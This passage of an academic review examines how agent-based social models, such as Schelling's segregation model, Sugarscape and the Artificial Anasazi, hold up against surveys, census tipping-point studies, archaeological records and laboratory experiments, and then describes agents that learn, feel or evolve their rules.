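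People may give an interviewer more tolerant answers than they would act on. Dederichs, Franken and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup preferences, segregation, and intergroup contact in neighborhoods and civic organizations*, tried to reduce this problem by making ethnic mix one of several features that respondents had to weigh. About 2,700 Dutch respondents repeatedly chose between two invented neighbourhoods that differed in rent, travel time, how well the neighbours knew each other, and the residents' age, education and ethnic background. Respondents without a migration background hardly distinguished between neighbourhoods with no Turkish or Moroccan residents and ones with 10 per cent, but they avoided those with larger shares. According to Radboud University, they would accept ten extra minutes of travel a day to live in a neighbourhood with no such residents rather than one with 25 per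 cent. The sample included only 56 people with a Turkish or Moroccan background, so the study provides much less evidence about their preferences.

Respondents who met few people from other groups in daily life had the strongest preferences for their own. If isolation strengthens this preference, segregation could reinforce itself in a way that Schelling's model excludes, because his agents' demands never change. But the same pattern would appear if people with strong preferences had chosen to live among their own group.

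Some people also act on such preferences. *Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change* compares American homeowners who had a neighbour of a different race move in next door with those who had one move in slightly further along the block. Both black and white owners were more likely to move when the newcomer was next door.

### Thresholds or gradual responses: the Bruch and Mare dispute

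Schelling's checkerboard agents are content if the share of neighbours from their own group meets a threshold, and discontented otherwise. In *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (2006), Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare asked whether his result depends on this threshold. Their simulations produced high segregation when households had thresholds, but not when a neighbourhood's appeal rose gradually with the share of the household's own group. They then studied people's responses to vignettes, which are drawings or descriptions of neighbourhoods like the Detroit cards, and found that these also changed gradually with a neighbourhood's racial makeup. They concluded that racial preferences alone might not explain how segregated American cities are.

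A small calculation shows why the shape of the utility function can matter. Suppose a household choosing between two neighbourhoods picks the one with more of its own group with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is how much higher its utility is there. One household gets 2 units of utility if at least half its neighbours belong to its own group and none otherwise. A second household's utility rises steadily from 0 to 2 as its own group's share of the neighbourhood rises from 0 to 100%. A third household's utility rises steadily from 0 to 20 over the same range.

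| Household | Picks 55% own group over 45% | Picks 80% own group over 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at half | 88% | 50% |
| Gradual, weak | 55% | 55% |
| Gradual, strong | 88% | 88% |

Near an even mix, a change of a few percentage points makes a household with a threshold preference choose the other neighbourhood, but it has little effect on a household with a weak, gradual preference. A small imbalance therefore grows in a city of threshold households and tends to fade in a city of weak gradual ones, as Bruch and Mare had found.

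In *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* (2009), Arnout van de Rijt, David Siegel and Michael Macy based their objection on households with strong gradual preferences. These households respond as sharply as threshold households near an even mix, and they go on preferring more of their own group well past the point where a threshold household stops caring. Gradual preferences can thus segregate a city at least as thoroughly as thresholds, provided that choices do not depend too much on chance. Van de Rijt and colleagues also argued, in a passage that Tsvetkova and colleagues quote, that even people who want diverse neighbourhoods can end up segregated if slight shifts in the ethnic mix matter to them.

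Bruch and Mare replied in the same issue of the *American Journal of Sociology*, in *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*. The exchange showed that the strength of people's responses, relative to chance, matters as much as their shape. Bruch and Mare had found that a result based on thresholds need not hold for people who respond gradually and weakly, while van de Rijt and colleagues had found that gradual responses do not by themselves prevent segregation. Which case describes a real city depends on how strongly its residents respond, and a simulation cannot determine that.

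Average answers do not show the shape of individual preferences either. The proportion of white Detroiters who would not move in rose steadily, from 27 to 50, 73 and 84 per cent, as the share of Black neighbours increased. This could happen if each person's reluctance grew gradually, or if each person had a sharp limit and those limits differed. Distinguishing the two requires several answers from the same person.

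Tsvetkova and colleagues argue that their classroom results count against the conclusion of van de Rijt and colleagues, because pupils who earned points for a partly mixed neighbourhood did not segregate. But those pupils often moved in a random direction, so small differences between places had little effect on where they went. The game shows that people can be insensitive to such differences, but it does not show what happens when people respond to them.

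### Harvesting a shared resource

No comparable experiment puts people into Sugarscape. The nearest parallel is *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), by Marco Janssen, Robert Holahan, Allen Lee and Elinor Ostrom, in which groups of five people moved figures around a grid on their computer screens and collected tokens worth money. An empty square was more likely to refill if the squares around it still held tokens, so a group that quickly harvested every token lost its future income.

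Groups with no way to coordinate stripped the grid well before time ran out. Letting participants pay to punish one another did not by itself raise the total harvest, but letting them talk between rounds did, because they could agree on when to start harvesting or who would collect where.

The experiment does not test Sugarscape directly, because Sugarscape's sugar grows back at a fixed rate however bare the surrounding squares are, so greedy agents can starve but cannot ruin the land for good. The agents also need sugar to live, whereas the participants only wanted to earn more. The experiment is still relevant to the bargain that Epstein and Axtell suggested for their polluted landscape. Agents that follow rule M cannot make that bargain, but participants who were allowed to talk agreed to hold back, even without a way to enforce their agreements.

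## Tests against census and archaeological records

In Schelling's tipping model, a neighbourhood can stay mostly white for years and then lose its white residents quickly once the minority share passes a critical level, the tipping point. Researchers can look for such sudden changes in the United States census, which counts residents by race every ten years in tracts of about 4,000 people.

### Tipping points in American cities

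Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, studied between 104 and 114 metropolitan areas from 1970 to 2000. They counted everyone except non-Hispanic whites as minority and estimated a separate tipping point for each city and decade. In their preferred method, the tipping point is the minority share at which a tract's white population grows at the city's average rate. White populations mostly grew faster than average in tracts below that share, and grew more slowly or shrank in tracts above it.

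Almost any city has such a crossing point, so evidence of tipping requires an abrupt drop in white population growth there. But a search through noisy data tends to settle on a point where growth drops by chance. Card and colleagues therefore located the point using a random two-thirds of the tracts and measured the drop in the rest.

The average tipping point was 12 per cent in the 1970s and 14.5 per cent in the 1990s, and individual cities' tipping points were typically between 5 and 20 per cent. Chicago's was 5.7 per cent in the 1970s and Los Angeles's about 15. At the tipping point, white growth dropped by 12 percentage points of a tract's initial population in the 1970s, 14 in the 1980s and 7 in the 1990s. In a tract of 4,000 people, 12 points means 480 fewer white residents after ten years. A few cities, including Pittsburgh in the 1980s, showed no abrupt drop.

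Tipping points were higher in cities where whites told interviewers they were more tolerant of contact between races. The gap in attitudes between Memphis and San Diego corresponds to a tipping point about 7.5 percentage points higher in San Diego, other things being equal. This links the census pattern to white preferences, although a comparison between cities cannot rule out other causes.

A drop of 7 to 14 points in a decade is far smaller than the complete departure of whites that Schelling's curves lead to, and only part of it came from whites leaving. Card and colleagues used satellite images to separate tracts with little open land from the rest. In the built-up tracts, the white population fell by 4.7 points at the tipping point in the 1990s, and the minority population rose by the same amount. In tracts with room to build, the white population fell by 6.1 points, but the minority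 population rose by only 2.4. Developers had been building homes there, mostly for whites, and built fewer once the tract passed the tipping point. Rents hardly changed.

### A test of the whole curve

Other work on the same census data found almost no tipping. Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, argued that an abrupt change at one point is necessary but not sufficient for Schelling's story. Suppose a third of whites will stay only if a neighbourhood is at least 90 per cent white, another third require 60 per cent, and the rest 30 per cent. If a neighbourhood slips to 88 per cent white, the first third leave. The neighbourhood then settles at 67 per cent white, which satisfies everyone who remains. It has tipped only from one mixed state to another, and each group lives in a neighbourhood fairly close to what it wanted.

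Easterly used more than 41,000 tracts to estimate a curve relating a tract's white share in 1970, across the full range of shares, to the change in that share by 2000. If there is a tipping point, tracts above it should become whiter and tracts below it less white. But on average, even almost entirely white tracts became less white, and only tracts with very few whites became whiter. When he let the curve sit higher or lower in each of 202 metropolitan areas, only the one around Johnson City, Tennessee, had a tipping point. When he adjusted for income and population density, a tipping point appeared only for very rich, thinly populated tracts, of which the sample contained six.

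About one tract in seven did go from a white to a nonwhite majority during those thirty years. But population density predicted the change better than anything else, and Easterly thought the main cause was whites moving from central cities and inner suburbs to outer suburbs.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The nonwhite population of the sample nearly tripled between 1970 and 2000 while the white population grew by 15 per cent, so the white share had to fall in most places. In Schelling's model, a neighbourhood just on the white side of the tipping point becomes whiter still. In Card and colleagues' model, tipping goes in only one direction. As minority demand for housing rises, a neighbourhood gradually takes in minority residents and remains stable until the tipping point, after which whites leave. Falling white shares in nearly all-white tracts are therefore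 evidence against Schelling's model but not theirs. Easterly's method could also miss real tipping, because a single smooth curve blurs abrupt changes at 5 per cent in one city and 15 per cent in another.

### Where neighbourhoods changed

In Schelling's tipping model, a tract can tip anywhere in the city, but in his checkerboard model, sudden change should concentrate at the edges of existing minority districts because people react to their immediate neighbors. Davis, Easton and Thies (2025), in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, tested these predictions by grouping adjacent tracts with the same largest group into clusters and counting how many tracts away each tract was from a boundary between clusters.

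The results strongly favour Schelling's checkerboard model. In the 1970s, the white share fell by more than 25 percentage points in 3,845 of 35,725 tracts, and over half of these tracts were directly on one side of a boundary or the other. The proportion rises to about 80 per cent when it includes tracts connected to a boundary by an unbroken chain of tracts that changed as much.

This contradicts Card and colleagues, who had found the largest drops far from minority districts. In the 1980s, white growth dropped by 20.6 points in tracts more than five miles from any that was at least 60 per cent minority, but by only 4.7 points in tracts within two miles of one. Davis and colleagues traced the disagreement to the suburbs, starting with Chicago, the most striking case in the earlier study. Card and colleagues' graph for Chicago shows only the average change at each minority share. Below the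 tipping point, individual tracts ranged from losing nearly all their white residents to gaining more than 300 per cent. The large gains were in thinly populated tracts at the edge of the city, where whites were moving into new homes.

Davis and colleagues then repeated the earlier analysis separately for three kinds of tract: suburban tracts, with fewer than 1,000 people per square kilometre; near urban tracts, which are inside a minority cluster or within two tracts of one; and the remaining urban tracts.

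| Tracts | Drop in white growth at the tipping point, 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | Tracts whose white share fell by over 25 points in the 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.1 | 13.6 | 7.3 | 10.8% |
| Urban, near a minority cluster | 6.8 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 24.8% |
| Urban, farther away | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 7.2% |
| Suburban | 13.8 | 19.6 | 3.3 | 3.8% |

The largest drops are in the suburbs, where racial change was rarest. Most suburban tracts on both sides of the tipping point were gaining whites, but those with more minority residents gained fewer. In the 1970s, the white share of suburban tracts changed by only 0.7 points more beyond the tipping point than before it. Whites choosing a new home were avoiding certain suburbs, which is a response to race but not the flight that the tipping model describes. Urban tracts far from minority clusters are the purest test of that model, and their drops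 in the 1970s and 1980s are indistinguishable from zero.

In the later version of Davis and colleagues' paper, tipping near minority clusters still appears in this analysis, but on average it is less than half the size of the earlier combined estimates. When they used a method that relies on tracts very close to the tipping point, the drops were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is evidence against a sharp threshold, but it is weaker evidence against Card and colleagues, who were willing to call a steep but continuous decline tipping.

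### Tipping points over time

The tipping point may have changed over time. Card and colleagues cite sociologists who found that in the 1940s and 1950s, neighbourhoods with more than a handful of black residents became almost entirely black within a decade, which implies a very low tipping point. Easterly suspected that tipping might describe the years before 1970 better than the period he studied. Kollmann, Marsiglio and Suardi (2018) later estimated tipping points in six cities for the 1930s as well as for 1970 to 2010.

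Blair (2023), in *Beyond Racial Attitudes*, estimated a tipping point, the minority share at which whites leave fastest, for each of about 38,000 census tracts. The average tipping point rose from 15 per cent in 1970 to about 41 per cent in 2010. Greater tolerance is only one possible reason, because whether people leave also depends on where they could go. Blair imagines a city with one all-white and one all-minority tract. If minority households move into the white tract, whites who dislike having minority neighbours gain nothing by leaving, since the only alternative has more of them, and the stronger their dislike, the more likely they are to stay.

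Schelling acknowledged that his curves did not restrict the alternatives available. Blair's estimates suggest that this omission has become more serious. In 1970, a city whose whites were one standard deviation more favourable to minority neighbours, relative to minority households, had a tipping point 7 percentage points higher. By 2010 that association had vanished. Over the same period, the association between the tipping point and the concentration of a city's minority residents, which affects where whites can move, grew from 1 point to 14. Blair inferred preferences from where people lived, so they also reflect how people feel about anything that tends to accompany minority neighbours, such as older housing.

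### Why a map cannot reveal its cause

Blair's difficulty is general. Schelling left discrimination and income out of his models, so he could not use the existence of segregated cities as evidence that individual choices had caused them.

Suppose 100 white and 100 black households live in a city with an expensive district and a cheap one. Seventy white and 30 black households can afford the expensive district, and all of them live there. The dissimilarity index is 0.4, although nobody considers race when choosing a home. The same map would appear if the two groups had equal incomes but estate agents kept most black households out of the expensive district. It would also appear if incomes were equal, agents were fair, and enough households of each race preferred to live among their own.

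Data on household income can separate some of these causes. In the first city, black and white households with the same income live side by side. Davis and colleagues note that the incomes of white and minority Americans overlapped substantially between 1970 and 2000, yet households of different races with similar incomes were much less integrated than sorting by income would predict.

Discrimination is harder to rule out. If estate agents show black buyers only homes beside existing black districts, racial change will concentrate at the boundaries, as it does on the checkerboard. The rent data are also inconclusive. Average rents rose with distance from the boundary into a white cluster, and three tracts in they were about 1.4 to 1.5 times those in nearby minority tracts. Whites may have been paying to live farther from minority residents, but the averages also reflect better homes. Davis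 and colleagues say that their evidence is not causal and defend the checkerboard as the simplest account that fits both the clusters and their growth.

*Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change* isolates reactions to a neighbour's race by comparing neighbours on the same block, who face the same schools, estate agents and local prices. This avoids much of the confounding from neighbourhood conditions, and the result holds after controls for income. It shows that some people act on racial preferences, but not how much of a city's segregation results from them.

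### The Artificial Anasazi

The Artificial Anasazi model applies the methods of Sugarscape to Long House Valley in north-eastern Arizona. Epstein, Axtell and several archaeologists tried to reproduce five centuries of the valley's population history. The Kayenta Anasazi, ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples, farmed maize there until they abandoned the valley around 1300. Epstein describes the model as a hybrid of a real environment and artificial people. Researchers had used tree rings, pollen and soil deposits to reconstruct how much maize each part of the valley could have produced each year. Archaeological surveys supplied estimates of how many households lived there and where.

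Each agent is a household of five people that needs 800 kilograms of maize a year, or 160 per person. At the end of each year, the household checks whether its stores and expected next harvest will be enough. If not, it takes the nearest unused plot that can feed it and settles close by. If it finds no such plot, it leaves the valley. Grown children form new households. Like Schelling's agents, the households are satisficing and myopic.

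Axtell, Epstein and colleagues reported the results in *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi in Long House Valley* (2002). After they adjusted the harvests and the rules for births and deaths to match the record, the simulated population followed the main rises and falls of the real one, including the rapid decline at the end. The settlements also shifted around the valley in broadly the same way. But the real valley emptied around 1300, while the simulated one still held a smaller population in small settlements on the best remaining land. Axtell, Epstein and colleagues concluded that the worsening environment could explain the decline but not why everyone left, which must also have had social or cultural causes.

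The good fit is weaker evidence for the households' rules than it appears to be. Marco Janssen rebuilt the model in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* (2009) and found that the fit depended on two parameters that adjust the valley's carrying capacity. He then compared the model with a much simpler estimate that set each year's population to the number of households the valley could feed. Modelling the agents' behaviour improved the fit only modestly over this estimate.

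The harvests enter the model as data. Households multiply when spare land can feed them and disappear when it cannot, so the population stays near the limit that the harvests set. Many other rules would keep it there too. Comparing the model's population with the historical record therefore mainly tests the reconstructed harvests, and it provides little evidence that families chose their fields as the agents do.

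### Fitting Sugarscape to data

Fitting a model to a historical record usually means running it many times with slightly different settings. Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, reduced the computation this takes for three models, including the basic Sugarscape. They used automatic differentiation, the technique that makes it practical to train large neural networks. It tracks, as a program runs, how much each result would change if an input changed slightly. One run can then show, for example, whether raising the agents' average metabolism would bring the simulated result closer to the data, and by how much.

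Sugarscape is hard to treat this way because its agents make all-or-nothing choices. If the best square in view holds 3 units and the next best holds 2, adding a hundredth of a unit to the second changes nothing. If the two are almost equal, the same addition can send the agent elsewhere and alter the rest of the run. The calculation therefore needs smooth approximations to these choices. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues checked the results against reruns of the models with slightly changed inputs. The approximations can become unreliable when a model's overall behaviour is far from what average interactions would produce.

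Their method returns a range of plausible settings instead of one best setting. This matters because many combinations can often reproduce the same data. They illustrate the problem with an epidemic that different social behaviours could explain equally well. A faster search makes these combinations easier to find but does not show which is right. The method also varies only the numbers in a given set of rules, so applying it to the Anasazi model would not reveal that a model without household decisions fits nearly as well.

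### What growing a pattern explains

Epstein's standard for such models is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence," where growing a pattern means producing it with an agent-based model. He applies the standard only to how patterns form. A proof that nobody on a segregated board would gain by moving may explain why segregation lasts, but not how it came about.

Under the motto, a set of rules that fails to produce a pattern does not explain it, but a set that succeeds is only a candidate explanation and, as Epstein concedes, possibly a weak one. When several candidates fit equally well, researchers need experiments to decide between them, as with the retirement model.

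The most informative result of the Anasazi model is its failure to reproduce the abandonment of the valley. Some simulated households remain, so by Epstein's standard the model does not explain why the real ones left. The harvest estimates may be too high, the model's households may be too reluctant to leave, or the model may lack something, such as ties to kin who had already left. A failed prediction counts against a set of assumptions without showing which one is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, and Epstein recognises it.

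A model's success in matching the records is less informative than its failure, because many different rules can produce the same pattern. The neighbour preferences in Schelling's model produce separate territories, but so do Sakoda's mutually suspicious groups, Zhang's house prices and Sugarscape's tribes, whose members have no preference about their neighbours. When Epstein set out his standard, he thought most of social science would be fortunate to have several competing accounts. He saw producing any account as the first task, which for segregation was finished long ago.

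Janssen's comparison raises a different objection. A graph of how many households the valley could feed fits the record almost as well as the full model, but it contains no interacting agents, so by the motto it does not explain how the population history emerged. A good fit therefore supports a rule only to the extent that the model fits worse without that rule.

The economist Robert Sugden's *Credible worlds* (2000) gives another account of what such models are for. As Hegselmann notes, its two main examples are Schelling's model and one by the economist George Akerlof. In Sugden's view, Schelling constructed an imaginary city rather than simplifying a real one, and readers draw conclusions about real cities from it much as they might draw conclusions about Cleveland from Baltimore and Detroit. The inference is stronger the more credible the imaginary city is, meaning that its assumptions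 fit together and agree with what is known about how people behave. Sugden compares this to the credibility of a realistic novel, whose characters need not be real people.

This explains why Schelling's checkerboard model persuaded so many readers without matching the map of any real city. Easterly similarly calls the tipping model a masterpiece as a demonstration that weak preferences could produce segregation, but too simple to explain how real neighbourhoods changed. The census studies also give some support to the checkerboard over the tipping model, because they found that change was concentrated at boundaries.

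The 1976 survey suggests that Schelling's assumption of mild preferences did not describe Detroit well, and his checkerboard also lacks the landlords, prices and estate agents of a real housing market. But a more credible model can still mislead about which assumptions matter. The Artificial Anasazi has a real valley, real droughts and families who need a definite amount of maize, yet those families' choices contributed little to its fit. Janssen discovered this only by comparing the model with an estimate that left out those choices.

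## Simulated agents that learn, feel or evolve their rules

Janssen left out the agents' choices, but other researchers have kept the agents and replaced the fixed rule by which they choose. Some made agents less rational than Epstein and Axtell's traders. Others let agents learn from experience or act out of fear, or had a program write the rules.

### Traders who bid at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in a laboratory market with programs that made random offers. The market was a double auction, in which buyers can bid and sellers can name asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place as soon as a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer had a private value for a unit of the good, and each seller had a private cost.

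Sunder (2022) recounts in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the idea came out of a university course. His students traded by hand in a market of six buyers and six sellers. Supply and demand crossed at 82 to 86 dollars, and prices soon settled close to that range, although none of the students knew either curve. They then wrote programs to trade in their place and asked him for one to compete against. The strategy he wrote with Gode took one line of code. A seller asked a random price between its cost and 200 dollars, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. These traders could not make a loss, but they had no memory and did not try to earn more.

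Twelve copies of this program then traded with one another. Their prices varied more than the students' but ended close to equilibrium. They achieved about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, almost the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this. Random traders without the no-loss limit did not reach efficient outcomes.

A market of four traders shows why the limit has such a large effect. Two buyers value a unit at 150 and 90, and two sellers have costs of 30 and 110. The best outcome is one trade between the buyer at 150 and the seller at 30, for a gain of 120. If nobody trades at a loss and trading continues long enough, the worst outcome is that the buyer at 150 trades with the seller at 110 and the buyer at 90 trades with the seller at 30. The gains are then 40 and 60, which add up to 83 per cent of the maximum. The better pairing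 is also more likely. If everybody makes one random offer, the buyer at 150 bids more than the other buyer 70 per cent of the time, and the seller at 30 asks for less than the other seller 74 per cent of the time.

*Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box* (Gode, Spear and Sunder, 2004) modelled a market closer to Sugarscape's. Its traders hold two goods and value them with the same kind of Cobb-Douglas function as Epstein and Axtell's agents. Each trader proposes exchange rates at random from those that would raise its own welfare. When the highest bid exceeds the lowest asking price, the two traders exchange a small amount at the midpoint. In all four simulated economies, trading led to an allocation that was Pareto-efficient to within half the size of one trade. The final allocations were near the textbook equilibrium but not at it, while the final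 prices were very close to the equilibrium price.

They also ran one session with 28 people, who exchanged green and red chips. Twenty-six of them ended better off, but the group fell short of an efficient allocation. The average price was 0.64 green chips per red one, against an equilibrium price of 0.49. The session doesn't show that random choice beats human judgement, because the people had to walk around the room to find partners and could trade only whole chips, while the programs traded through an auction in much finer amounts.

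### What the random traders imply for Sugarscape

Prices close to equilibrium are poor evidence that the traders reason well. Gode and colleagues' random traders, like Sugarscape's agents, accept only exchanges that benefit them and do not look for a better partner or price. The random traders still reached efficient allocations, even without the maximising that Epstein and Axtell's agents do when they choose where to move.

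The comparison has limits, because the random traders met in an auction that showed everybody the best offers, whereas Sugarscape's agents deal only with their neighbours. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, recall that in Edward Chamberlin's classroom market of 1948, people met at random and bargained privately, and they traded at volatile prices and missed some of the possible gains. Vernon Smith's double auctions of 1962 removed most of this loss. The way Sugarscape's agents meet therefore probably explains more of their missed gains than their reasoning does.

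Gjerstad and Shachat dispute that the auction's rules explain the result. Gode and Sunder had treated the no-loss limit as a budget that the market imposes. But while a market can stop a buyer from spending more money than she has, it can't stop her from paying more than the good is worth to her, because nobody else knows that value. The limit is therefore the trader's own refusal to trade at a loss, which economists call individual rationality. The name "zero intelligence" understates what these programs do. Sugarscape's trade rule includes the same refusal.

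They also deny that the random traders' prices converged. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for simulated traders that used past offers and trades to estimate which of their own offers others would accept. Stable prices thus seem to require some learning, even though an efficient allocation does not. In an auction for single units, scattered prices do not reduce the group's total gain, because the price only determines how the buyer and seller divide it.

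*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the 1993 result and found that it depends crucially on a subtle assumption about how the auction operates.

### A city of learners

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that have led to the highest total reward. Sert, Bar-Yam and Morales (2019) used this method in a simulated city based on Schelling's model, in *Segregation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning and Agent Based Modeling*.

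Two types of agent live on a 50 by 50 grid. Each agent sees the 11 by 11 block of squares around it and its own remaining lifetime, then stays put or moves one square. A neural network, shared by all agents of the same type, estimates the total future reward from each of the five actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Early on, agents act mostly at random so that the network has varied experience to learn from. A reward loses 2 per cent of its weight for each step of delay, so a reward 34 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. These agents can therefore accept a loss now for a gain later, which Schelling's agents and Sugarscape's foragers never do.

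| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| An agent of the same type comes into view | +1 |
| An agent of the other type comes into view | −1 |
| Surviving one more step | +0.1 |
| Staying still or trying to enter a blocked square | −1 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Killing an agent of the other type | 0, 25, 50 or 75, depending on the experiment |

An agent that kills one of the other type also lives one step longer. Sert and colleagues call the reward for this an interdependence reward, because it gives each type a reason to seek out the other. They ran each of the four experiments ten times, for 5,000 steps each time, and measured how evenly the two types were spread, using windows of three sizes.

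When a kill earned nothing, the types quickly separated into patches. Segregation fell with each increase in the reward, and at 75 the types were spread almost uniformly. Sert and colleagues conclude that ties between groups can integrate a city even if both groups want to be apart. But a kill worth 75 outweighs the arrival of 74 agents of the other type, so the mixing follows almost directly from the rewards. The ties in the model also consist of hunting, and Sert and colleagues acknowledge that such hostile dependence could end in polarisation.

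These agents gain from every additional like neighbour, so the experiment does not test Schelling's claim about mild preferences either. Agents that maximise such a payoff segregate completely even if they do not learn.

The agents also developed a division of labour that is harder to predict from the rewards. As the reward for killing rose, hunters formed larger groups. They were much younger on average than the whole population, while older agents stayed in sheltered areas among their own type. Sert and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the United States census and found that more segregated tracts have older residents. The correlation was 0.4, which accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation between tracts, and people grow old in segregated places for many reasons besides avoiding danger.

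### Foragers who watch each other

Sugarscape's foragers see food and treat one another as obstacles. *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026) describes foragers trained by reinforcement learning in a world where food is invisible. After an agent finds a target, the others can briefly see that it has succeeded. Agents earn rewards only for finding targets, yet they learn to gather in groups. In earlier work on learned flocking, researchers typically rewarded agents for matching their neighbours' velocity, so the reward itself encouraged flocking.

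The learning foragers gather because a successful neighbour is a clue to where food is, whereas agents crowd onto Sugarscape's hills because each one sees sugar there. Each would go to the same square if the other squares in view were empty.

### Fear, evidence and company

Sugarscape's rules have no place for emotion. Epstein added it in the final volume of his trilogy on agent-based modelling. Epstein, in *Agent_Zero* (2013), introduced an agent whose behaviour depends on three parts:

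- **Emotional:** The agent learns fear by association, according to equations that psychologists developed for conditioning in animals. Each attack adds a fraction of the distance still left to maximum fear, and fear fades gradually once the attacks stop.
- **Deliberative:** The agent estimates the risk of attack as the average share of attackers it has seen nearby over a limited number of past steps.
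- **Social:** The agent adds the fear and risk estimates of the others in its network, each multiplied by the strength of the tie. Ties grow between agents with similar emotions.

An agent's solo disposition is the sum of its own fear and risk estimate. Its total disposition is its solo disposition plus those of the other agents, weighted by the strength of its ties to them. The agent acts when this total exceeds a threshold. For example, three agents might have ties of strength 0.5 and a threshold of 0.55.

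| Agent | Fear | Estimated risk | Solo disposition | Total disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, attacked often | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| B, attacked less | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| C, never attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Only A would act alone, but all three act as a group. C has neither fear nor evidence of danger but joins in because of the other two.

*Inverse Generative Social Science* describes a model of violence that Epstein uses to demonstrate the agent. Three connected agents occupy a landscape whose other inhabitants are each represented by a single square. Two of the occupiers wander around the north-east, where some inhabitants ambush them at random, and the third stays in the peaceful south-west. An occupier whose total disposition exceeds the threshold destroys every square within a fixed radius, whether or not the inhabitants there have attacked anyone.

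The destruction stops the ambushes, and the agents' estimated risk falls to zero. Fear fades much more slowly, so the two mobile agents keep destroying peaceful squares well outside the area of the attacks. The example can produce the same result. If the estimates drop to zero and A's and B's fear fades only to 0.45 and 0.35, their totals are 0.625 and 0.575. Both stay above the threshold, although neither would act alone, while C stops.

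Epstein argues that this behaviour is irrational in the economist's sense. A rational agent stops when further action costs more than it gains, and here the agent itself estimates that the gain is zero. Destroying peaceful squares doesn't relieve the agent's fear either, because fear in these equations depends on attacks and time. Epstein also points out that rational choice theory takes preferences as given, while his model is meant to show how a baseless fear could arise and spread.

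Any model that adds a slowly fading fear to an estimate of risk will produce action that outlasts the danger, so the run is a demonstration rather than evidence about people. Epstein cites a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Dolf Zillmann and colleagues, in which mitigating circumstances reduced retaliation by moderately aroused people but had no appreciable effect on extremely aroused people. The experiment supports the general idea, but it does not show that fear and estimates of risk simply add together. Epstein treats the sum as a starting point and has proposed another version, in which fear distorts the estimate.

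### Temperance in Sugarscape

Lasquety-Reyes (2019), in *Towards Computer Simulations of Virtue Ethics*, put a similar mixture of motives into Sugarscape to simulate temperance, the virtue of moderation, as the outcome of a conflict between desire and judgement. Instead of storing sugar, his agents have a level of health that falls at every step, and they eat whatever food they reach. A patch holds one, two or three units. Eating one unit raises an agent's health by one point and eating two raises it by two, but eating three makes the agent ill and lowers its health by one. By custom, nobody may eat more than one unit at a time, and any agent that sees another do so punishes it.

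Before approaching a patch, an agent adds up four scores:

- **Physical:** This rises from 0 to 3 as the agent gets hungrier.
- **Emotional:** This equals the number of units on the patch. For three-unit patches it drops by one with every past illness.
- **Cognitive:** The agent adds a point for each time that amount of food did it good, and subtracts one for each illness or punishment.
- **Social:** This is positive for one unit. For larger amounts it is minus the number of past punishments, multiplied by a factor that grows as the agent eats in company.

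The agent may go to the food only if the total is above zero. Lasquety-Reyes works through an agent that meets three-unit patches repeatedly:

| Meeting | Physical | Emotional | Cognitive | Social | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Eats and falls ill |
| Second | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 | Eats and falls ill again |
| Third | 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 | −2 | Refuses |

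When the agent meets the food a second time, it has already learned that the food is harmful, but it eats it anyway. The first illness lowered its health, which made it hungrier and so more willing to eat the food again. Sugarscape's original agents can't make this mistake, because more sugar is always better for them.

Lasquety-Reyes describes individual agents from two runs. In the first, five agents shared a 5 by 5 grid for 50 steps. One agent ate three units at two meals and two units at three meals, and from its eighth meal onwards ate only one unit at a time. In the second run the grid was 10 by 10, so agents met less often. One agent ate two units several times before anyone saw it. When the punishments began, its earlier good experiences outweighed them, and it kept breaking the custom.

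Lasquety-Reyes remarks that the second run resembles a habit formed in childhood, but two agents are too few to show how often either history occurs. He presents the model as a proof of concept and does not measure survival or inequality, so it doesn't show whether temperate agents would change Sugarscape's collective results. The custom also does his agents little harm, because they lose only 0.3 points of health per step and a single unit of food lasts them more than three steps.

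### Letting a program find the rules

In all these models a researcher wrote the rule, or at least the rewards, and then observed the resulting pattern. In September 1992, a month after the memorandum that led to Sugarscape, Epstein proposed that the researcher choose the pattern and a program search for rules that produce it. He now calls this inverse generative social science. Vu et al. (2019) describe agent designs as the outputs of such a model instead of its inputs.

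The researcher specifies the target, the factors that agents may consider, and the ways of combining them, such as addition or division. A genetic program then assembles many candidate rules, runs the simulation with each, and scores how close the result is to the target. It discards the worst rules, alters parts of the better ones at random, and exchanges parts between them. It repeats the process until it reaches a limit, such as a fixed number of generations.

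Gunaratne, Hatna and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a Schelling-type city in *Generating Mixed Patterns of Residential Segregation*. Their target was a board with both segregated and integrated areas, as in some real cities. The rules could draw on six factors: the share of like neighbours, the neighbours' average age, the distance to a new home, how isolated that home is, how satisfied its neighbours are, and the agent's history of moving. The maximum score was one-third.

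| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Best evolved rule: moving habit and share of like neighbours | 0.305 |
| Second-best rule, with four factors | 0.226 |
| Share of like neighbours alone, as in Schelling's model | 0.061 |

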